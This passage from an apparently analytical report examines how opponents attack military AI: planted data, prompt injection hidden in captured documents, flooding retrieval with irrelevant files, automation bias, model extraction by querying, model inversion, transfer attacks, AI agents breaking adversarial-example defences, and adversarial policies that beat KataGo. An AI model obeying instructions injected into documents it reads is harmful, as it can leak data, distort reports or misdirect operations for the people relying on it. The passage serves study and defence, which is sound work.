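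The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about stories that it knew the network was pushing, and some of its prompts imitated a user who already believed the story or wanted help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues' figures are a better guide to what ordinary users see, but intelligence analysts often ask about subjects that fall into data voids, such as a depot outside a small town or the owner of an obscure shipping company. Ten planted pages about a famous battle would be lost among thousands of others, but ten about the depot might be the only ones available. Both tests also used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages are out of date.

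Adversaries can plant photographs too. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media, according to Wood and colleagues. A Russian intelligence service could post an officer's photograph on a fake profile that gives the person's job as dentist, and wait for the company to collect it.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

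Prompt injection uses commands hidden in documents to try to change what a language model does, whereas a planted page only gives the model a false claim. It works because the model receives the developer's rules, the analyst's question and the retrieved documents as one long sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the rules and the question and to treat the documents only as information. But this behaviour is learned, and nothing in the basic design guarantees that a model will not obey a command inside a document.

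The analyst may never see the hidden text, since the reason for using the software is to avoid reading every document.

The harm depends on what else the model can access. ExecutiveGov describes one experiment in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which researchers hijacked a smart home system. In both, the model had access to more than the text. A military model that only writes summaries cannot send secrets to anyone, but it can leave out a report or describe a rumour as a confirmed fact. If a model can also assign drones to search an area, a hidden instruction might make it send them to the wrong area.

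Even for a model that only summarises, a successful injection is worse than a false report. If one of 40 documents is a false report, the model may detect that the others contradict it, but a hidden instruction in one document can affect how the model treats the other 39.

Getting the text in front of the model may be easy, because intelligence services actively collect the enemy's documents, and soldiers who capture a laptop full of files in a foreign language have good reason to let a model read them first. Getting the model to follow the instruction is harder, because the attacker doesn't know which rules the developers have written or how they have trained the model to resist, and can't test the attack on a classified network.

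However, the attacker may be able to practise on a similar system. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior US official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, an attacker could develop an injection against the commercial version and hope that it also works on the internal one. There is no publicly confirmed case of prompt injection misleading a military system in a war, but as with poisoning, this is weak evidence either way.

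### Burying the evidence

An opponent can also hide the truth without lying. When an analyst asks a question, the system usually searches its files and passes only the most relevant documents to the language model. Suppose it passes on 20 documents, and five documents in the files reveal where a missile brigade is. If the opponent adds 100 documents that match the search equally well but contain nothing useful, the model will receive on average 20 × 5/105, or about one, of the five.

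The 100 documents could be accurate articles about the brigade's history, its football team and its last parade.

Decoys also overload a system, but they leave a visible queue of alerts, so the staff know they are falling behind. Here the search tool drops the important documents without warning, and the summary reads as smoothly as usual. A model that can read more at once is harder to swamp. If it could take in 1,000 documents, the opponent would need about 5,000 irrelevant ones to get the same result. Language models can produce that many in an afternoon, but the documents would still have to get into the files and rank as highly as the real ones.

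### Deceiving the operator through the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be a particular problem when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the operator is in a hurry. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster, and several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

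In a controlled test of the problem, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

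The participants came from the general public, they risked nothing by being wrong, and no enemy was trying to corrupt the advice. Trained officers might do better, though they might do worse when short of sleep. The result is still a concern for the Pentagon's plan to give advanced models to its three million military and civilian personnel, because many of them will know a little about AI, and the experiment found the bias in people with that level of knowledge.

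A deceiver can plant evidence for what the operator already expects, because people are less likely to check an answer that agrees with their own view. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the software may also be biased towards answers its operators want to hear. If a commander is sure that the attack will come in the north, the software and the commander may both accept weak evidence of tanks there, even though equally weak evidence from the south would prompt questions. The Allies used the same approach in 1944 when they encouraged Germany's existing belief that they would land at Calais, which was much easier than creating a new belief.

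Analysis software can make a lie seem more credible. An officer who would dismiss an anonymous post about tanks may take the same claim seriously when the software includes it in an assessment with a confidence level of 91 percent.

### The fabricated video

In a NATO experiment in late 2025, planners made the opposite mistake and ignored sound analysis. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, supplied the false material. Rauschenbach, in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, writes that experienced military planners received detailed, verified reports showing no imminent threat, alongside a fabricated news video. They repeatedly disregarded the reports and, because of the video, ordered military action in a fictional region.

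Rauschenbach heads the company's public-sector business and concludes that armed forces urgently need automated deepfake detection. The company's account doesn't give the number of participants, how many wanted to act or how long they had to decide, and it describes no control group. To measure the video's effect, the organisers would have needed a second group that received the same false claim as a written news item and a third that received no false claim. Some planners might have ordered action even without the false claim, because people in a war game tend to expect a war.

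Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats Reality Defender's account without comment from NATO, which does not appear to have published its own results. The experiment was part of the Innovation Continuum, a programme that an official at NATO Allied Command Transformation describes as a "fast lane from concept to combat readiness". Such a programme is a reasonable place to demonstrate a product, but the demonstration can't support the company's claim that the results were unequivocal. It shows that, on at least one occasion, some experienced planners preferred a vivid fake to an accurate report.

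If that happens in real headquarters, a deceiver may not need to fool the software. The planners' trusted tools and reports were right, and a little more automation bias would have helped them.

### When the staff stop believing it

An opponent can gain as much from distrust as from misplaced trust. Suppose a system gives the right answer 95 times in 100, and the staff working without it are right 80 times. An opponent then feeds it false data that makes five more answers in every 100 wrong. If the staff keep using the system, they make 10 mistakes in every 100 judgements. If they discover the deception and switch it off, they make 20, without any further action by the opponent. In this example, the loss of trust adds 10 mistakes, twice as many as the false data.

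Going back to older methods also takes time and people. Blake's opinion piece in Defense Daily, *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority*, argues that commanders who can't be certain of their data will have to fall back on the slower methods that AI was supposed to replace. Those methods may no longer be available, because a headquarters that loses confidence in its software in the middle of a war will not have enough staff on hand to use them. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that with Maven, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

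An adversary might make staff distrust a system merely by claiming to have corrupted it. Conti makes this argument about covert poisoning, and it applies at least as well to false inputs, because the adversary could make the claim believable by planting a few harmless fakes that the staff are sure to find. The staff would then have to wonder what else they had missed.

Adversaries can exploit total distrust as easily as total trust, but some doubt is essential. Officials prevented a dangerous mistake by rechecking the report on the Chinese ship. However, analysts who remember that episode may hesitate over the next warning about a suspicious cargo, even if it is true.

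## What can an opponent learn about a military model, and how much does it help?

The Russian crews who painted stripes on their trucks were guessing how Ukrainian drones recognise a truck, and they had to drive the trucks to find out if they were right. With a copy of the drones' model, they could have photographed a truck in fifty paint schemes and used the model to score each one before driving. An opponent might get such a copy, or something close to it, by capturing a drone, stealing files, querying the system or starting from the same public software.

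### Captured drones

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. One struck an apartment building on the way and killed three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that an onboard computer costing a few hundred dollars chose the final target. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read the code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that they could also see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course.

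A list of targets is useful even to people who know nothing about machine learning. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, one of the drone's targets, to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware doesn't say that the captured code prompted this, but a city can't cover everything, and defenders with a list would know what to cover first. The terrain pictures could also reveal planned attacks. If a drone carried pictures of the approach to a power station that Russia had not yet attacked, the defenders would know where to move their guns.

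An opponent would want the model's weights to compute a disguise. Neither account says whether the investigators recovered them, but a computer that runs a detector has to store the detector's weights, and an engineer could probably copy them if they weren't encrypted.

Ukrainian specialists have also taken apart the V2U, another Russian drone that picks its own targets. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, writes that drones intercepted in mid-2025 had mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had none. The Ukrainians learned from this that there was no longer an operator's signal to jam. Recovered software also suggested that a cargo version was under development.

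Much of this work concerns hardware. A Russian intelligence report on a damaged Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone that Ukraine uses, praised the quality of its chips, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). In ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), Ukraine's defence intelligence service says that its own studies help identify foreign parts and block their supply.

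### The Hornet's "brain"

Russia has put particular effort into the Hornet, the American-made drone that hunts Russian trucks. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had captured and disassembled one but did not have the software that makes it work. Vesti's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026) quotes the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin as saying in December that engineers had since opened the drone's "brain" and made it fly "in its sleep", on simulated missions where it found targets, until they understood how it worked.

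There is no independent confirmation, and Kuzyakin has a drone business to promote. But the method is plausible, and it could get around encryption, because a drone that flies without an operator has to decrypt its own weights. If engineers can switch on a captured drone and feed it simulated camera images, they can query its model as a black box as often as they like, recording what it picks out without reading the weights.

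The Hornet's makers seem to have expected it to be captured. Yuri Knutov, a Russian military expert, told the newspaper Vzglyad that its brittle foam body shatters when it falls and that it carries several detonators, which also protect its secrets. Knutov expected the breakthrough to help Russia jam the Hornet's radio frequencies and reuse its vision system, but he did not list better camouflage as a benefit.

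Kuzyakin has said that analysing a captured drone "tells us much more about [the enemy] than any agent or captured drone operator". Thakur, a retired Indian fighter pilot who quotes the remark, explains that an autonomous drone's tactics are stored on its chips, whereas a human pilot's are in the pilot's head.

Self-destruct charges have to work almost every time. Bondar cites a report of about 2,200 launches of one version of the Molniya drone in September 2025. If only one drone in 1,000 came down with a readable computer, the chance of at least one such capture in a month would be about 89 percent (1 − 0.999²²⁰⁰). Maven's models run on servers far from the front, so they don't face this risk.

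### Copying a model by questioning it

An opponent needs a hacker or an insider to steal a model from a server. The file may be small. A detector with 10 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

An outsider can extract a model by querying it, without stealing it. Suppose the outsider can submit pictures to the toy tank detector, with its 10,000 weighted pixels, and see the scores. If a picture is black except for one white pixel, the score will be exactly that pixel's weight. By submitting 10,000 such pictures, one for each pixel, the outsider can recover the whole model.

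An outsider can't read the weights off a real network so neatly, but can submit many ordinary pictures, record the answers and train a new model on the pictures, using the answers as labels. The copy will have different weights but give similar answers.

A system that answers only "tank" or "no tank" reveals much less, because each answer carries at most one bit of information. An outsider who has no idea whether each of the toy model's 10,000 weights is positive or negative would need at least 10,000 answers to find out, even with perfectly chosen questions. Collecting that many is feasible only where outsiders can query the model freely.

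### Recovering the training data

Queries can also reveal what a model was trained on. In model inversion, an attacker adjusts an image step by step until the model gives high confidence to a label such as "tank". This is the gradient method in reverse, since the aim is to strengthen the model's answer. Attackers often use an image generator trained on public photographs to keep the result looking like a photograph.

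Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a tool to measure how much an image classifier leaks in this way. It reconstructs images for every class and scores the leak from 0 to 100 on four measures:

- Quality loss: how often a separate classifier, trained on other data, puts the reconstructed images in the right class.
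- Feature loss: how often a vision-language model's written description of an image points to the right class.
- Label loss: how often such a model picks the right name for an image from a list.
- Model stealing loss: how well a copy trained further on the reconstructed images recognises the target's own training pictures.

"Loss" here means lost privacy, so a high score is bad for the model's owner. The tool averages the four scores and rates an average above 65 as high risk and one below 55 as low risk.

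The team first tested three common architectures trained on ten classes of everyday pictures. With one captioning program, VGG16 scored 69, MobileNetV2 scored 64 and ResNet50 scored 56. An army could therefore reduce the leak somewhat by choosing a different architecture. Increasing the number of reconstructions per class from ten to 100 made little difference.

A VGG16 model trained on five classes of military vehicle leaked much less, scoring 41. The score rose to 46 after the researchers tuned their tools on the model's own training pictures, which gave the attacker the data it was supposed to be stealing. Even then, the copied model recognised only 26 percent of the pictures, while random guessing would get about 20 percent right. The score of 46 is the average of four measures. One of them, quality loss, was as high as 97 because the method keeps only images that the target already classifies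 correctly. The other three averaged 29.

This is reassuring, but the target model was right only about 70 percent of the time. Shumaker and colleagues attribute the smaller leak partly to this low accuracy, so a more accurate model might leak more.

They warn that leaked training data could reveal an army's capabilities, intentions, vulnerabilities and operational plans. If a model had a class for a missile launcher that its owner had never shown in public, an opponent could infer that someone had photographed the launcher. Snow in the reconstructed backgrounds might suggest preparation for a winter campaign, and a missing class would suggest a type of object the model can't recognise. But inversion tends to produce a typical member of a class rather than a particular photograph, and nothing in the vehicle test was clear enough to support such conclusions. The Ukrainians could read a target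 list directly from the unencrypted code in the Molniya drones.

### Watching what gets hit

An army that can't query an enemy's model can still watch which of its own vehicles the enemy attacks. Russia has an advantage here because it knows which of its trucks arrived safely.

An opponent who tests disguises in combat can lose many vehicles learning whether they work. Suppose Ukrainian drones hit 10 percent of plain Russian trucks on a road and 5 percent of striped ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of seeing one that isn't there, the Russians would need about 430 journeys by each kind of truck and would lose around 65 trucks. If the Ukrainians retrained their model halfway through, the answer would be out of date.

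By watching a weapon in action, an opponent can also learn whether a model is guiding it. The Russian company ZALA Aero says that one of its Lancet attack drones struck a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked like human steering. If a human was steering, a pattern meant to confuse software would have been useless against the Lancet.

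### Parts that anyone can download

The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector that the V2U's makers have trained for the job. An opponent who knows this already has the architecture and lacks only the training images and the final weights. Bondar also describes Russia as adapting open-weight language models, such as Llama and Qwen, for government and military use. Opponents can download the same models and practise attacks on them, although they won't have Russia's changes.

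Companies and soldiers give away more in public. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that guides the drone in its final approach. Bondar found a similar name, IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones, which use the software to look for faults in energy infrastructure. She concluded that the two were probably the same. A similar name is weak evidence, but it gives an opponent a civilian product to examine.

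### Five attackers at RAND

Zhang and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Their target was the small network that sorted everyday pictures into ten classes with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker without its weights trained a substitute, used the fast gradient sign method to alter pictures to fool the substitute, then tried those pictures on the target. The team assumed that the attacker guessed wrong about anything it didn't know.

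| What the attacker had | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training data | 65 | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

A completely ignorant attacker lost only 10 of the 65 points. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time, so a model with 18 percent accuracy is almost useless to its owner. When the team blurred the ignorant attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the target model's accuracy rose only to 20 percent.

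The reason is transfer. Two models that learn the same task from similar pictures come to rely on many of the same features, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the other. The toy tank detector shows how close the match has to be. An attacker with the true weights lowers its score by 1 by changing every pixel by 0.01. If a substitute has the right sign for a share *p* of the weights, the correct changes lower the score and the wrong ones raise it, so the total drop is

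*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The picture of a tank scored 0.8 before the attack. A substitute model with 95 percent of the signs right lowers the score by 0.9, and the detector misses the tank. One with 75 percent right lowers it by only 0.5, and the attack fails. If the attacker then doubles the change to 0.02 per pixel, or about five brightness levels out of 256, the score drops by 1 and the detector misses the tank. An attacker can therefore make up for poor knowledge of the model with a larger change, as long as the substitute gets more than half the signs right.

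RAND's test may exaggerate how well attacks transfer to a fielded system. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images so uniform that, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the attacker could easily train a similar model. An opponent imitating a model trained on classified radar images would have much less suitable training data. The attacker's guess about the architecture, though wrong, may also have been close. The main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the substitute 32, but a note describes a three-layer network. If 64 and 32 are actually layer widths, the substitute was only a narrower version of the target.

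The test could also understate transfer, because military developers often start from public models that an opponent can also use. GeoThreat, for example, fooled a commercial model using only public substitutes. All five attacks also pushed accuracy close to the level of guessing, which left little room for differences between them to show. A fainter change to the pictures might have separated the well-informed attacker from the ignorant one more clearly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on models it uses.

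### Is secrecy worth the trouble?

They also advise the Pentagon to protect weights and training data first. In a note, they concede that these details gave their attacker only a minor advantage and that protecting them has drawbacks.

Secrecy probably helps the defender more than those 10 points suggest. The RAND team could count how many altered pictures had fooled the target, but a real attacker without the model can't. A commander may be willing to send a convoy past enemy drones under a disguise that has fooled a captured model 95 times in 100, but would be much more reluctant to rely on one tested only on a home-made substitute, even if the disguise is just as good.

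After a drone is captured, its original owner can retrain the model or switch to one kept in reserve. The owner has some advantage in speed. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence ministry laboratory told The Kyiv Independent (*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*) that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three, so it may have changed them one to three more times before the countermeasure is ready. These estimates cover whole drones, including their navigation and electronics, and a new coat of paint takes far less time.

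A captured model also keeps some of its value after the detector is retrained, because engineers will often reuse the architecture and most of the training pictures. That leaves the captor in roughly the position of RAND's second attacker, who did almost as much damage as the attacker who had the weights.

Secrecy also keeps out people who might find faults before the enemy does. TNO had to collect its own vehicle pictures from the web, and RAND measured the value of military secrets on a set of pictures that included dogs and ships. Their results show what can go wrong, but not how an army's own model would perform. An army could admit outside testers with security clearances, though each one adds to the risk of a leak. That risk hardly matters for a model that flies on thousands of cheap drones, because the enemy will probably have a copy soon anyway, but it matters more for a model that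 never leaves a guarded server.

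## How can an opponent use its own AI to find weaknesses and gain position?

An opponent that captures a drone's model still needs specialists to find its flaws, but AI agents can now do part of that work for a few dollars. Opponents also use AI to locate forces from public data. Researchers have trained programs to beat a specific AI system by playing against it repeatedly.

### Finding ships and aircraft

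In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a group linked to Iran had used its AI model, Claude, to work out where US naval forces were and to recommend targets. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* says the group drew on satellite images, ship and aircraft tracking data and the captions of public military photographs. Ynetnews' *Iran used American AI to track US Navy ships* (2026) adds that the group looked for vulnerabilities. Anthropic banned the account and passed the information to the US government. Claude is not available in Iran, but people there can get around the block with a foreign phone number and a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Homeland Security Newswire mentions reports that Iran also used commercial models to find and target US bases, though the naval case is better documented.

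None of this material was secret. Nikita Shah, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told CBS News that AI was making Iran's existing methods faster and more efficient. Speed matters a lot when targeting ships because they move, and the area to search grows with the square of the time since the last picture. A picture that is 12 hours old leaves 144 times as much sea to search as one that is an hour old. AI can shorten only part of the delay, since the satellite company may take hours to release the picture. A week-old picture of an air base is still useful because the runway doesn't move, although the aircraft may have left.

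Anthropic could see what the group asked and what Claude answered, but presumably not what the group did with the answers. Its report is therefore good evidence that people linked to Iran wanted help with targeting, but much weaker evidence that the help was useful.

Chinese companies openly sell similar analysis. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that before the war with Iran, MizarVision produced detailed counts of American aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A second company, Jing'an Technology, says it located more than 100 US warships and recorded more than 100,000 military movements in a few days early this year. It also released what it called a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. US officials doubt that such companies can intercept those communications.

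MizarVision claims to have tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Yet analysts told the newspaper that the operation surprised Beijing. The company may have exaggerated, or it may have seen the ships gather but nobody in Beijing worked out what they would do. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence is under pressure after such failures and is using the companies' publicity to look better informed.

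Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, acknowledged that adversaries were providing information they shouldn't, but said that "ultimately we move things around". Relocation protects aircraft better than fuel depots, which are harder to move.

### Agents that break defences

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image models against adversarial examples, and other researchers have broken more than thirty of these defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break such defences on their own. It used 51 defences from code that researchers had released and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

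For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images. It must alter the images so that the protected model gets them wrong, and in colour photographs it may not change any pixel by more than eight brightness levels out of 255. The attack succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level. A computer can check this by counting errors, so nobody has to judge the attack.

The team's own agent works in four steps:

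1. It gets the protected model to run on an image and return an answer.
2. It rewrites the code so that it can calculate a gradient. This is often the hardest step, because many defences process the image in a way that leaves no useful gradient.
3. It tries a single step of the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient points in a helpful direction.
4. It takes many small steps to produce the final images.

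In the March 2025 version of the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the released code. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of about 21 percent. The models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that were not in that version. In the final version that July, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the released defences. Their best combination of agents broke 37 percent of the released defences and 87 percent of the course exercises.

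Those scores are more than a year old, and a current agent would probably do much better. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that models are generally outpacing security tests. *Claudini* (2026) reports that by March, agents had devised new algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

The test gives the agent the defence's complete code, which an army would keep secret. It also lets the agent edit pixels, whereas in the field someone would still have to paint a pattern on a truck and fly a drone over it. Agents would therefore help an opponent most after it captured a drone. If it obtained each new version of the drone's model, it could look for new weaknesses within days, without needing a specialist for every version. The drone's owner already has the model and can run the same agents on it before sending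 the drone out.

Agents can also help an opponent break into the computers around a model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects, largely because sophisticated attacks need many experts, and that agents will ease the shortage of experts. The research group Epoch AI points out that finding a software flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Anthropic tested models on 41 known flaws. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those since Claude Opus 4.6 made progress towards turning them into working attacks.

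Better break-ins would greatly help counter-AI by making pixel-editing attacks, such as GeoThreat, more practical against an enemy's own satellite images.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

An opponent can also exploit an AI system's decisions, even when the system perceives everything correctly. The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat one particular AI agent by exploiting its habits.

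KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before it moves, it uses the network to search through possible continuations, and the more positions it examines, the better it plays. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network about any position, but couldn't see the weights. It would have learned little from losing every game, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

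A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

Researchers trained a second attacker against the corrected version of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took the equivalent of running one high-end graphics processor of the time for six years, about 14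 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

This attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it was trained to handle the positions that its own style produced, and large rings under attack were apparently rare among them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often did not detect that it was losing until one move before the ring was captured.

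People can learn the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions in which an opponent was attacking a ring. Within months the original attacker was losing nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it recovered by attacking rings in a slightly different way.

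In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness. Either they or Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against each defence.

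| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers won by capturing rings. The rings differ only slightly to a human, and a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them. The programs learned to recognise particular versions of the trick but did not generalise to others. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and gets into serious trouble. An attacker using this trick won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

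The defences did make attacks require more computing. One attacker won 81 percent of games against the program produced by the nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Stopping any one known attack also took little computing. Over the nine rounds, the team used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to train the defender to resist them. But the defender has to withstand every attack, and the final attacker, whose 42 percent win rate appears in the table, needed only about a quarter of the computing that went into the program it beat.

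### From the Go board to the battlefield

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind KataGo, now also helps to train self-driving cars and mobile robots. Before the work on KataGo, researchers had trained adversarial policies against simulated robots. Those robots played worse than humans, so it was possible that the weakness would disappear as programs improved. KataGo's defeat makes that unlikely, so an army should not assume that a drone that wins every exercise will also beat an enemy who has studied it.

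The attacker practiced against an unchanging opponent in an exact simulator, for as many games as its computers could run. These conditions are much harder to reproduce in war.

Engineers who capture an autonomous drone could connect it to simulated cameras, as Russian engineers reportedly did with the Hornet. If each simulated mission takes ten minutes, one drone running nonstop would need 19 years to fly a million missions. If the engineers can copy the drone's software onto 1,000 ordinary computers, a million missions take about a week. Encryption that prevents copying could therefore protect the drone's tactics well, even if the engineers can still switch it on. Battlefield simulations are also much less accurate than simulations of Go, so some of the tricks the engineers find would exploit flaws in the simulator and fail against the drone in the field.

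Planning software on a guarded server is even harder to practise against. Wang and colleagues tested their KataGo attacker on two other Go programs without letting it practise against them. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are high for a player that amateurs can beat, but too low to base an offensive on. The human expert did much better against Leela Zero by understanding the attacker's trick and adapting it. An army might likewise use AI to find a weakness in a commercial planning program, then have officers work out how it applies to the enemy's version.

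Some weaknesses take far less practice to find. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) reports that the Marines who approached DARPA's robot under a cardboard box worked out how to beat it in a day.

An attacker who knows the rules a system follows can also calculate an attack instead of practising it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes a self-driving car as a set of states, such as keeping its lane, slowing, passing, parking and stopped. Different sensors govern the moves between states, and some are easier to fool than others. The attacker looks for the best sequence of deceptions to make the car stop.

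Suppose the attacker can make the car slow down 80 percent of the time, but can then make a slowing car stop only 10 percent of the time. The chance that both deceptions work is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent. Making the car start to park works only 40 percent of the time, but a parking car can be made to stop 60 percent of the time, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent. The attacker should therefore start by making the car park, even though that first step is less likely to work. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out what the car does when a deception fails, which the full method includes. Choi and colleagues call their paper work in progress and haven't tried the method on a real vehicle. The method also requires complete knowledge of the car's states, but an opponent might be able to infer much of the equivalent information about planning software that follows published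 military doctrine.

War also differs from Go in a way that helps the attacker. KataGo had the correct position of every stone and still lost. An army's software can make the same kind of mistake, and its data on enemy positions may also be wrong. However, KataGo played without human oversight, whereas an officer watching the army's software might notice something odd. The software's own estimates of its chance of winning would be little help to the officer if, like KataGo's, they stayed above 99 percent until it was too late.

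### One reserve and two roads

Suppose a defender has one reserve unit and two roads to guard, and its software sends the reserve to whichever road looks busier. If the attacker hides its movements well enough that both roads look the same, it has a 50 percent chance of finding its road open. If it then sets up decoys on the other road, and these draw the reserve there 90 percent of the time, the attacker's chance of an open road rises to 90 percent.

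The attacker has to know the rule, but doesn't need millions of games to learn it. If the reserve follows the busier-looking road in ten feints out of ten, the chance of this happening by coincidence is one in 1,024. But ten feints take a lot of resources, and a defender who notices them may change the rule.

The defender could respond by sending the reserve to the quieter road. That would be right 90 percent of the time until the attacker noticed and put the decoys on the road it meant to use. The attacker can counter any fixed rule in this way. If the defender tosses a coin instead, the attacker's chance returns to 50 percent however it uses its decoys.

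By tossing a coin, the defender also gives up the value of true reports. Suppose that when the attacker uses neither decoys nor concealment, the software picks the right road 80 percent of the time. If a share *d* of attacks come with decoys and the rest are unconcealed, the software sends the reserve to the wrong road with probability

0.9*d* + 0.2(1 − *d*) = 0.2 + 0.7*d*

This equals the coin's 50 percent when *d* is 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the attacker uses decoys less often than that, the defender does better by trusting the software, even though decoys will sometimes fool it badly.

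The defender can also compromise by following the software half the time and tossing a coin the other half. An attacker who uses decoys then finds an open road 70 percent of the time, and an attacker who doesn't finds one 35 percent of the time. Researchers have developed training methods for poker and the board game Stratego that search for a mix of moves no opponent can exploit, and Wang and colleagues suggest trying them in Go. A battle has many more options than two roads, and the defender seldom knows the probabilities. Commanders may also be reluctant to explain a defeat by saying they chose the road at random.

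### Will AI favour finding or hiding?

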